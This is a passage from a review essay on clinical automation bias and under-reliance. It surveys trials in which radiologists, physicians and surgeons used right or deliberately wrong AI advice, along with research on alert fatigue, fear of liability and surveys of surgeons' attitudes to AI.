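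Another eye-tracking study suggests that such tools may help partly by reducing how much radiologists search. According to RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with an AI tool and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. This uses limited reading time well if the tool has marked the right areas, but if the tool has missed a cancer, the same habit draws attention away from it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers raised this concern. In the British study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

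The British readers had little experience with AI tools, and the study used only one company's product. Readers who had used a tool for a year might search less because they relied on it, or more because they had learned what it tends to miss.

### Inexperience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), the best-known experiment on wrong advice, compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

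| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience helped only when they were wrong. The benefit was clearest when the suggestion overstated how suspicious the breast looked. On the researchers' measure of bias in these cases, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

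These figures do not show how far wrong advice lowered accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. The 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, the Romanian residents agreed exactly with the experts in slightly under half of their unaided readings. If the inexperienced radiologists here would have managed about 50% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

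The pretend tool also makes the results harder to apply in a hospital. A real tool tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of image, such as those with dense tissue or an old surgical scar. Some of these mistakes will be more convincing than the errors a researcher assigned, and others will be easier to spot. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

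Sánchez also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40, or 30%, is far above that of tools in clinical use. If the 60-point gap held in practice, a tool that was wrong in 3% of cases would lower inexperienced readers' overall accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points compared with a perfect tool, against 18 points at the experiment's rate. But the gap might widen when errors are rarer. Readers who met a wrong suggestion once a month would have fewer chances to become suspicious than those in the experiment, who met one every few minutes, and might accept a larger share of the mistakes.

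*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) with and without the tool's marks. Some of the marks were false, and the researchers counted how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable:

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
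|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Very experienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

All three groups performed about equally well without the tool, and false marks did not change the very experienced group's figure. The false marks included harmless variations in anatomy, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of these can recognise one even when the software marks it. Experience may therefore protect readers by giving them better grounds for disagreeing, rather than by making them more sceptical of machines. But each group had so few readers that one or two unusually careful people could have produced much of the pattern.

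Experience seems to help less against omissions. The British screening readers had a median of 14 years of experience, yet they still missed many of the cancers that the tool had not marked. Knowing what a harmless variation looks like does not help a reader who never examines the area closely. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, go further and argue that experts are no better protected than beginners, because complacency is partly a habit that people learn from systems that usually work. They cite a 2023 crossover study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were linked to the AI misleading them, although all of those clinicians denied this in interviews.

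### Trust built by early success

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the tool's credibility. A radiologist who agreed with all ten had good reason to expect the tool to keep being right. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few results, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure, which gives (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. The tool was right in only 70% of the remaining cases, so radiologists who kept following it may have been reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample.

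The experiment can't show that the early successes caused the later errors, because no group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. To test this, researchers would have to give everyone the same cases and vary only where in the sequence the wrong suggestions came.

Two experiments on chest X-rays that used the same materials provide weaker evidence. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians a mixture of right and wrong advice. In the later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was right. The researchers compared similar cases in which the advice was right and found that physicians in the earlier experiment had rated AI advice lower. Seeing the supposed AI make mistakes may have led physicians to find it less credible even when it was correct, but the two groups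 were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

However, lower trust may not lead clinicians to reject more bad advice. In the 2021 experiment, the radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from an AI system rather than a human, but they followed it just as often. This fits the survey of German dermatologists, in which stated trust explained little of the variation in how far respondents moved towards the tool's answer.

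In an editorial on the British study that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser describes how trust could become dangerous over time. Radiologists used to a tool that performs well might not notice when an update to the tool or the mammography machine makes the tool perform worse. Their initial trust was justified, but they would see nothing in their daily work to show that it no longer was.

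### Anchoring and the effort of checking

People often stay too close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia" beside a chest film may look for signs of pneumonia and stop when she finds something that could pass for one. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment, where the advice appeared with the film. They also note that physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software can supply an answer before the physician has formed one.

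Some of their results fit this account. They tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine on eight cases, two of which came with wrong advice. Whether the advice was right or wrong made an especially large difference in two cases where the abnormality lay in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. Physicians who were confirming the suggested diagnosis would be unlikely to look there. But these are also the cases physicians would find hardest without advice, so the pattern doesn't prove anchoring.

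The proper test would randomise the order, with half the clinicians recording their own answer before seeing the advice and half seeing the advice first. Comparing existing experiments is a poor substitute. The German dermatologists answered first and seldom abandoned a correct answer, but their tool, task and scoring all differed from those in the X-ray studies.

Clinicians may also accept wrong advice because checking it is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Sánchez makes the related suggestion that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working it out from the beginning. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial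 has tested.

If checking the tool's answer is the problem, showing clinicians what it was based on should help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

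Each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

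| | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial included unaided judgements, so it could show that wrong advice left clinicians less accurate than no advice. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. At these rates, a tool without heatmaps would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

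According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The heatmaps should have made these errors of commission easy to catch. For example, when a model had based its prediction on the patient's age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction.

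The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible but a full recovery is not. Perhaps the clinicians didn't know how to read the heatmaps. A patch of colour on a chest X-ray can easily look like a finding, and a clinician who mistakes it for one will think the heatmap supports the diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics.

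### Time pressure

Janhonen and colleagues attribute complacency partly to workload and time pressure, and an editorial accompanying the *JAMA* trial predicted that the usual shortage of time would make such errors worse. Both claims are plausible, because a clinician with two minutes per patient has less opportunity to check the tool's answer, and accepting it is the quickest way to finish. But none of the experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to more or less time, so both claims remain informed guesses.

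Clinicians can accept wrong advice even when they are not pressed for time. In a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 and published in 2026, physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than 12 minutes for each. They could consult other medical resources and were free to ignore the AI's advice. Those whose advice contained errors still did considerably worse.

### Physicians who had trained to use AI

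*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of whether training protects physicians against bad advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Half were randomly assigned to receive unaltered diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The other half received recommendations from the same model, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

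Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

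Three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, their reasoning scores on the altered ones fell by about 28 points. The trial measured how physicians responded to errors that the researchers had planted, so it matters little to this result that newer models probably make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o.

The course evidently did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, because, as Sánchez observes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. An untrained group might have lost 14 points too, or 25. (The same group later ran a trial of nudges intended to reduce such errors.)

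### Whether the machine matters

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so a misleading referral letter or a colleague's mistaken opinion could have lowered the scores just as much. On this view, the trial shows that physicians reason worse from bad information, but not that they give special weight to advice from a machine.

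The objection applies to more than one trial, because researchers often score errors in a way that assumes automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, an answer counted as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Like the traditional definition of over-reliance, that rule includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone and those who would have accepted the same suggestion from a consultant.

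A control group that received the same wrong advice, in the same words, from a human source could settle whether physicians are biased towards machines. If physicians made equally many mistakes with both sources, there would be no need to suppose such a bias. If they made more when the advice was labelled as AI, the difference would measure the added effect of automation. The experiment would also need a group that received no advice. Qazi and colleagues compared altered with unaltered recommendations without such a group, so a difference between their groups could reflect the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

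Gaube and colleagues had already compared human and AI labels on advice about chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers randomly told participants that it came from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Both specialties were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. This is the best available evidence for the objection, but it doesn't exclude a modest effect of the label. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the label's main effect was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08).

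Their experiment also shows how much individuals differ. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 41.7% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 17.3% were right both times. Among radiologists, 27.5% were wrong both times and 28.3% were right both times. Gaube and colleagues call the people who were wrong both times susceptible, but two cases are very few. Even without advice, a physician who gets such cases right half the time would miss both a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how often that happened.

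In the later experiment with the same X-rays, however, physicians were more accurate when a label attributed the correct advice to AI than when it named a human radiologist. If the AI label makes physicians more willing to accept correct advice, it might also make them more willing to accept wrong advice, but this experiment didn't include any. The comparison may also depend on which human the label names, since physicians might reject a mistake more readily if it came from a junior colleague than from an experienced radiologist. It is also unclear whether results for a short diagnosis beside an X-ray apply to a language model's long, fluent argument.

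Two other experiments contain parts of the needed design. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 cases either alone or with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, which omitted the right one in half of the cases. This experiment had a group without advice but no human adviser. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared the doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure that intensive care doctors chose under four conditions: no advice, information from human peers, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with an explanation. These choices can show how much each source influences a doctor, but they rarely have a single right answer, so errors are hard to count.

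How a hospital should respond when clinicians accept wrong advice depends on whether they defer to software in particular or would accept the advice from any source. If they defer to software, changing how they regard it might help. If they are vulnerable to wrong information in general, the hospital has more to gain from making the advice easier to check and from finding the tool's errors before clinicians see them. Finding errors early is especially worthwhile with software because its errors can affect more patients. A mistaken colleague usually misleads one team about one patient, but a model that associates old age with pneumonia can repeat the same mistake with old patients in every hospital that uses it.

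## Why clinicians ignore correct advice

Besides following wrong advice, clinicians sometimes keep a wrong answer after a tool has offered the right one. This under-reliance harms patients through errors the tool could have prevented, and those errors are hard to find afterwards. If a surgeon follows wrong advice and cuts a bile duct, an investigator can connect the advice with the injury. But if an emergency doctor dismisses a correct warning of a collapsed lung and sends the patient home, the case looks like any other missed diagnosis. The hospital discovers the warning only if somebody compares old alerts with patients' later outcomes.

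Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments to judge 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The doctors then saw the output of a commercial AI tool, which was right on every X-ray used, and said whether they would order a CT scan. On the X-rays with a small, subtle pneumothorax, the doctors first answered "no" 339 times. After seeing the tool's mark, they said they would order a scan in 211 of those cases (62.2%) and would not in the other 128.

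In some of those 128 cases, the doctor may have believed the mark but decided to treat or observe the patient without a scan. The survey's wording also seems to have confused people, because the two answers contradicted each other in 30.2% of all responses. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how often doctors ignore correct advice. Studies that asked for the diagnosis twice measured this more reliably and found that doctors ignored correct advice more often. The German dermatologists accepted about a tenth of the useful corrections, and the endoscopists in the Barrett's trial accepted about a third.

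### When it is reasonable to disagree

Clinicians often have information that the tool lacks. A tool might suggest appendicitis in a patient who had their appendix removed 20 years ago in another country, because nobody entered the operation in the record. A surgeon who sees the scar is right to ignore the suggestion.

Even a clinician who reasons perfectly will sometimes reject correct advice. Suppose a surgeon is 99% sure of a diagnosis, and surgeons who feel that sure are right 99% of the time. A tool that is right in 90% of cases, and whose errors are independent of hers, then disagrees with her. She should still be about 92% sure, so she should keep her diagnosis. The tool will be right in about one in 12 such disagreements, and a researcher will then count her decision as under-reliance even though it was reasonable.

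The calculation changes if she is overconfident. If surgeons who feel 99% sure are right only 80% of the time, the tool's disagreement should lower her confidence to 31%, as in the earlier example, and she should switch. She can't tell from how sure she feels whether she is overconfident.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha et al., 2026), a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, describes a related danger. A surgeon who has already settled on a diagnosis may notice the AI outputs that support it and play down those that contradict it. The tool then can't act as a second opinion, and the surgeon may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

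### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Overconfidence is one reason clinicians move too little towards good advice. They may also misjudge how much the advice adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 professional radiologists whose data Martin also analysed.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's health system. They saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality, but it had no access to the clinical history. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same X-ray both with and without the AI,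 and about half of this group had at least two weeks between the readings. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists at another hospital.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the reference standard by 4%, which is evidence that they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than either alone.

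To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The formula is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is the number of times likelier it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The model is then

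log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

In the model, b is the weight the radiologists gave the AI's prediction and d is the weight they gave their own reading. Both equal 1 for a perfect reasoner. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own reading nearly full weight.

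Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI then gives a prediction that is ten times as likely in diseased patients as in healthy ones. If that evidence is entirely new to her, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, her probability rises only to 35%, so she would probably still leave the disease out of her report.

If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI's predictions too little weight, they would benefit less than they should, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that the predictions could not make their decisions worse. The predictions did make the radiologists less accurate in some cases, particularly when the AI was unsure or the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. The researchers attribute this to a second mistake. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent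 of their own estimate, even though both were based on the same X-ray and much of what the AI had detected was already part of that estimate.

Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can move a clinician's estimate in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 20% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a dense shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%, while the AI puts it at 40%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction points towards disease because it is above the 20% average. But if the AI usually gives 80% or more to diseased patients with a shadow like this one, a prediction of only 40% suggests that the shadow is harmless, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she instead raises her estimate to about 73% at the estimated weights.

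Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this mistake would affect the radiologist's estimate. They measured error as the distance between the probability she gave, from 0 to 1, and the reference standard.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent evidence, she moves | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
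| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Average accuracy stayed the same because the large improvement in the first row and the smaller losses in the other two almost exactly cancel out. Simply urging radiologists to rely more on the AI could therefore backfire, since accuracy would rise further in the first row but fall further in the last.

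The radiologists do not seem to have been careless, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and their readings were about as good as the original ones made in the hospital. But the AI's effect varied considerably between individuals, and 48% of them improved on average with it. The reference standard was a panel's opinion, although the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

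Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. This follows only if radiologists keep making the same mistakes when they combine the AI's opinion with their own. If they learned to combine the two correctly, the best policy would assign many more cases to radiologists using AI.

### Physicians and language models

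*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial that became well known for a similar gap. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

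The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

The trial can't show whether doctors ignored good advice, although many people concluded that they had. The physicians did not record an answer before consulting GPT-4, so nobody knows how often they rejected a better answer from it. Some may never have received one. Goh and colleagues point out that a language model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, and 16 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had never used it or had used it less than once a month. A physician who asks a narrow question about one symptom won't get the full analysis that the researchers got by entering the whole case. The scoring may also have widened the gap, because it gave points for listing findings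 for and against each diagnosis. A language model does this at length, but a physician with about nine minutes per case may not.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 92% matters less than the finding that access alone barely helped. That finding did not hold for every task. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a second trial, in which 92 physicians made decisions about testing and treatment with or without GPT-4. According to Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025), those who had it performed better and spent more time on the cases. They still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

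A third study did collect physicians' answers before they saw the AI's advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see either a white man or a Black woman as the patient. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. On two questions they then read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, and on the other two they could chat with GPT-4. They could change their answer each time.

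Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The physicians needed the most help with the first question, where only 12% initially chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Across both groups, the net gain equals about two fifths of the initially wrong answers. The physicians were clearly willing to change their minds, but they left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

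The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. GPT-4 was also given a text that described the subtle abnormality on the patient's heart tracing, whereas the physicians had to spot it in the image. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the patient belonged in the same risk category either way. The study used only one patient's case, but the 2026 experiment with CORA, in which each physician answered 16 questions, also had a net gain equal to about two fifths of the initial errors.

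### Alerts that come too often or too late

Clinicians ask a chatbot for advice when they want it, whereas an alert interrupts them. Alerts are usually about problems that most patients don't have, so even if a tool is fairly accurate, most of its alerts can be false.

Suppose 2% of patients on a ward will develop a serious complication. A tool warns about 80% of those patients and wrongly warns about 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in seven is right. A nurse who dismisses an alert after a quick look at a healthy patient is usually making the right decision. But after several weeks she may stop looking, which researchers call alert fatigue. Sepsis alerts are a common example. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alerts, but the tool would then miss more of the patients who need help.

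Clinicians often ignored advice from older software. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, so the figures don't measure under-reliance. For example, a doctor may override a correct alert about a drug interaction because she already knows about it and has lowered the dose.

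Alerts about blood pressure during surgery combine several of these problems. Pressure often falls under general anaesthesia, and patients who spend longer with low pressure have more kidney and heart injuries afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial tool, analyses the pressure wave in an artery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that pressure will soon drop too low. The anaesthetist may have only minutes to find the likely cause and decide whether to give fluid, give a drug or wait. Treatment has risks, and the pressure might not have fallen even without it.

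*Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 214 patients. In one group, anaesthetists received an alert when the score passed 85, along with a flowchart suggesting what to do. The main outcome combined how far and for how long the patient's average arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The median was 0.14 mmHg in both groups, so the alerts made no difference to this outcome.

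Anaesthetists gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The researchers suggest that the alerts came too late, that the flowchart was too complicated, or that the anaesthetists ignored the alerts. Each problem would need a different remedy, since a simpler flowchart would not help an anaesthetist who doubts the alert. In the episodes where anaesthetists did intervene, guidance was associated with less low blood pressure. But they chose when to intervene, so randomisation does not protect that comparison from bias.

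A smaller trial in Amsterdam had a very different result. In *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020), Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues analysed 60 patients and report that median time with low pressure was 8 minutes with the alerts, compared with about 33 under ordinary care. The combined measure was 0.10 mmHg with the alerts, compared with 0.44. Patients who received ordinary care in Amsterdam had about three times as much low pressure as those in the American trial, so there was far more for the alerts to prevent.

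Both trials used blood pressure, a process measure, as their main outcome. Neither was large enough to show whether patients had fewer kidney or heart injuries. A tool can make anaesthetists act earlier without making patients healthier, particularly if low blood pressure is partly a sign of how ill the patient already was.

### Fear of blame

A clinician may also reject advice she thinks is probably right because she expects to be blamed if it is wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues ask whether a surgeon is negligent if she follows a flawed recommendation and the patient is injured, and whether she is negligent if she ignores a recommendation that was better than her own plan.

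Malpractice law compares a surgeon's conduct with what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would have done. This standard gives her little guidance on using a new tool, because there is no settled practice yet. Hashimoto and colleagues write that surgeons are currently responsible for their decisions. Developers might also be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a risk, and hospitals for introducing or supervising a tool badly. A surgeon who expects to be solely liable has some reason to prefer the treatment she would have chosen without the tool.

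Rejecting an AI's advice may not protect a physician from blame when a patient is harmed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a study in which about 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose patient had come to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged physicians more leniently if they accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual treatment, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection.

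Clinicians look more at fault for a missed diagnosis when they ignored correct AI advice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the tool had also missed it. For a missed cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

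If radiologists shared the jurors' view, fear of a lawsuit would make them less likely to dismiss an AI's finding, even when they had good reason to think it false, and they would order more follow-up tests. But mock jurors know how the case ended, whereas a radiologist has to decide about every mark without knowing which ones are false. The experiments also can't show what clinicians believe about the courts, which is what would affect their decisions.

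Agarwal and colleagues tested whether fear of liability might lead radiologists to raise their estimate of the chance of disease when the AI indicates disease but refuse to lower it when the AI finds nothing. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and this made them more accurate. This form of fear of blame therefore can't explain the main pattern in the experiment, though it might matter more in a hospital, where a missed disease can lead to a lawsuit.

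### What surgeons say about AI

Surveys show that many surgeons have doubts about AI advice. *Surgeons’ perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making* (Cobianchi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 650 trauma and emergency surgeons in 71 countries, conducted between late 2021 and August 2022. The surgeons rated the importance of 11 aids to decision-making from 1 to 5. Training, guidelines and meetings with colleagues from other specialties each averaged more than 4, while machine learning and AI averaged 3.56. Opinions varied most on AI. Surgeons who knew less about AI tended to trust it less, but the survey can't show whether teaching them about it would make them trust it more.

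*German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Henn, Vandemeulebroucke et al., 2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 263 respondents with a median of 22 years' experience. For patients with sudden abdominal pain, 60% thought AI could help decide who needed attention first, but only 45% thought it could make the right diagnosis and 25% that it could prevent unnecessary treatment. Almost all (99%) considered the physical examination important in deciding whether to operate urgently, and software that works from the patient record can't check the abdomen for rigidity.

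The surgeons' greatest worry was losing their own skill in making decisions, which 81% feared. A surgeon who wants to keep that skill might disregard advice even from a tool she considers accurate. Yet only 19% thought that AI should have no part in clinical decisions.

Both surveys predate much of the recent progress in AI, and surgeons with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The wording of the question also matters. In the survey of intraoperative AI mentioned earlier, 75.5% of surgeons said they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI, which is much easier to agree to than trusting a particular tool's diagnosis.

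Clinicians' opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how they use it. Only 16% of the radiologists who worked with Agarwal and colleagues considered the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, yet as a group they gave its predictions about a quarter of the proper weight. The Turkish emergency doctors rated their tool 8.1 out of 10 for usability but ordered no scan in 128 cases where it had correctly marked a pneumothorax they had missed. The radiologists tested by Gaube and colleagues rated AI advice lower but followed it just as often. A surgeon who says in a survey that AI can't diagnose abdominal pain might still change her mind when a tool points to a blocked artery on the scan.

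## AI risk predictions and the surgeon's decision to operate

When a tool points to a blocked artery, the surgeon can check the scan, but a predicted complication rate gives her only a number to interpret for her patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* notes that a prognosis does not identify the best treatment.

### From a number to a decision

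A surgeon may use an AI prediction to revise her own estimate of an operation's risk. She then compares that estimate with the risk of not operating, the expected benefit and what the patient wants. If she operates, she may also use the prediction to change the care around the operation, for example by booking an intensive care bed.

An AI prediction can change a surgeon's estimate of risk without changing her decision to operate. Suppose that only survival matters, and that a surgeon thinks a patient has a 25% chance of dying with an operation and a 40% chance without one. After seeing the tool's prediction, she lowers the first figure to 13%. Her estimate has almost halved, but she was going to operate anyway. If she had put the risk without an operation at 20%, the same revision would have led her to operate when she otherwise wouldn't have. Predictions should therefore change decisions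 mainly when the risks with and without an operation are close.

Most surgical calculators also predict outcomes only with surgery, not without it, because developers fit them to the records of patients who had the operation. Those records leave out people whom surgeons considered too frail for it, so the predicted risk may be too low for the patients a surgeon is unsure about operating on.

Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, worry that a team may treat a high risk score as an unspoken veto on surgery, without asking what will happen to the patient if they don't operate.

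### Lower estimates, same decisions

The experiment that most clearly separates surgeons' risk estimates from their decisions to operate used a conventional statistical calculator, not a machine-learning model. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues (2016) gave 779 American surgeons four written cases and randomly assigned some of the surgeons to see the calculator's figures as well. The surgeons estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, and rated how willing they would be to operate.

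In a case of appendicitis, the calculator put the risk of serious complications or death from surgery at 5%. Surgeons who saw this figure estimated the risk at 13.4% on average, and those who did not estimated it at 24.4%. Because the surgeons were randomly assigned to the two groups, seeing the figure probably moved their estimates more than half of the way to 5%. The German dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards their tool's assessment.

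Yet the surgeons were no more willing to operate. Their average rating across the cases was 3.7 out of 5 in both groups.

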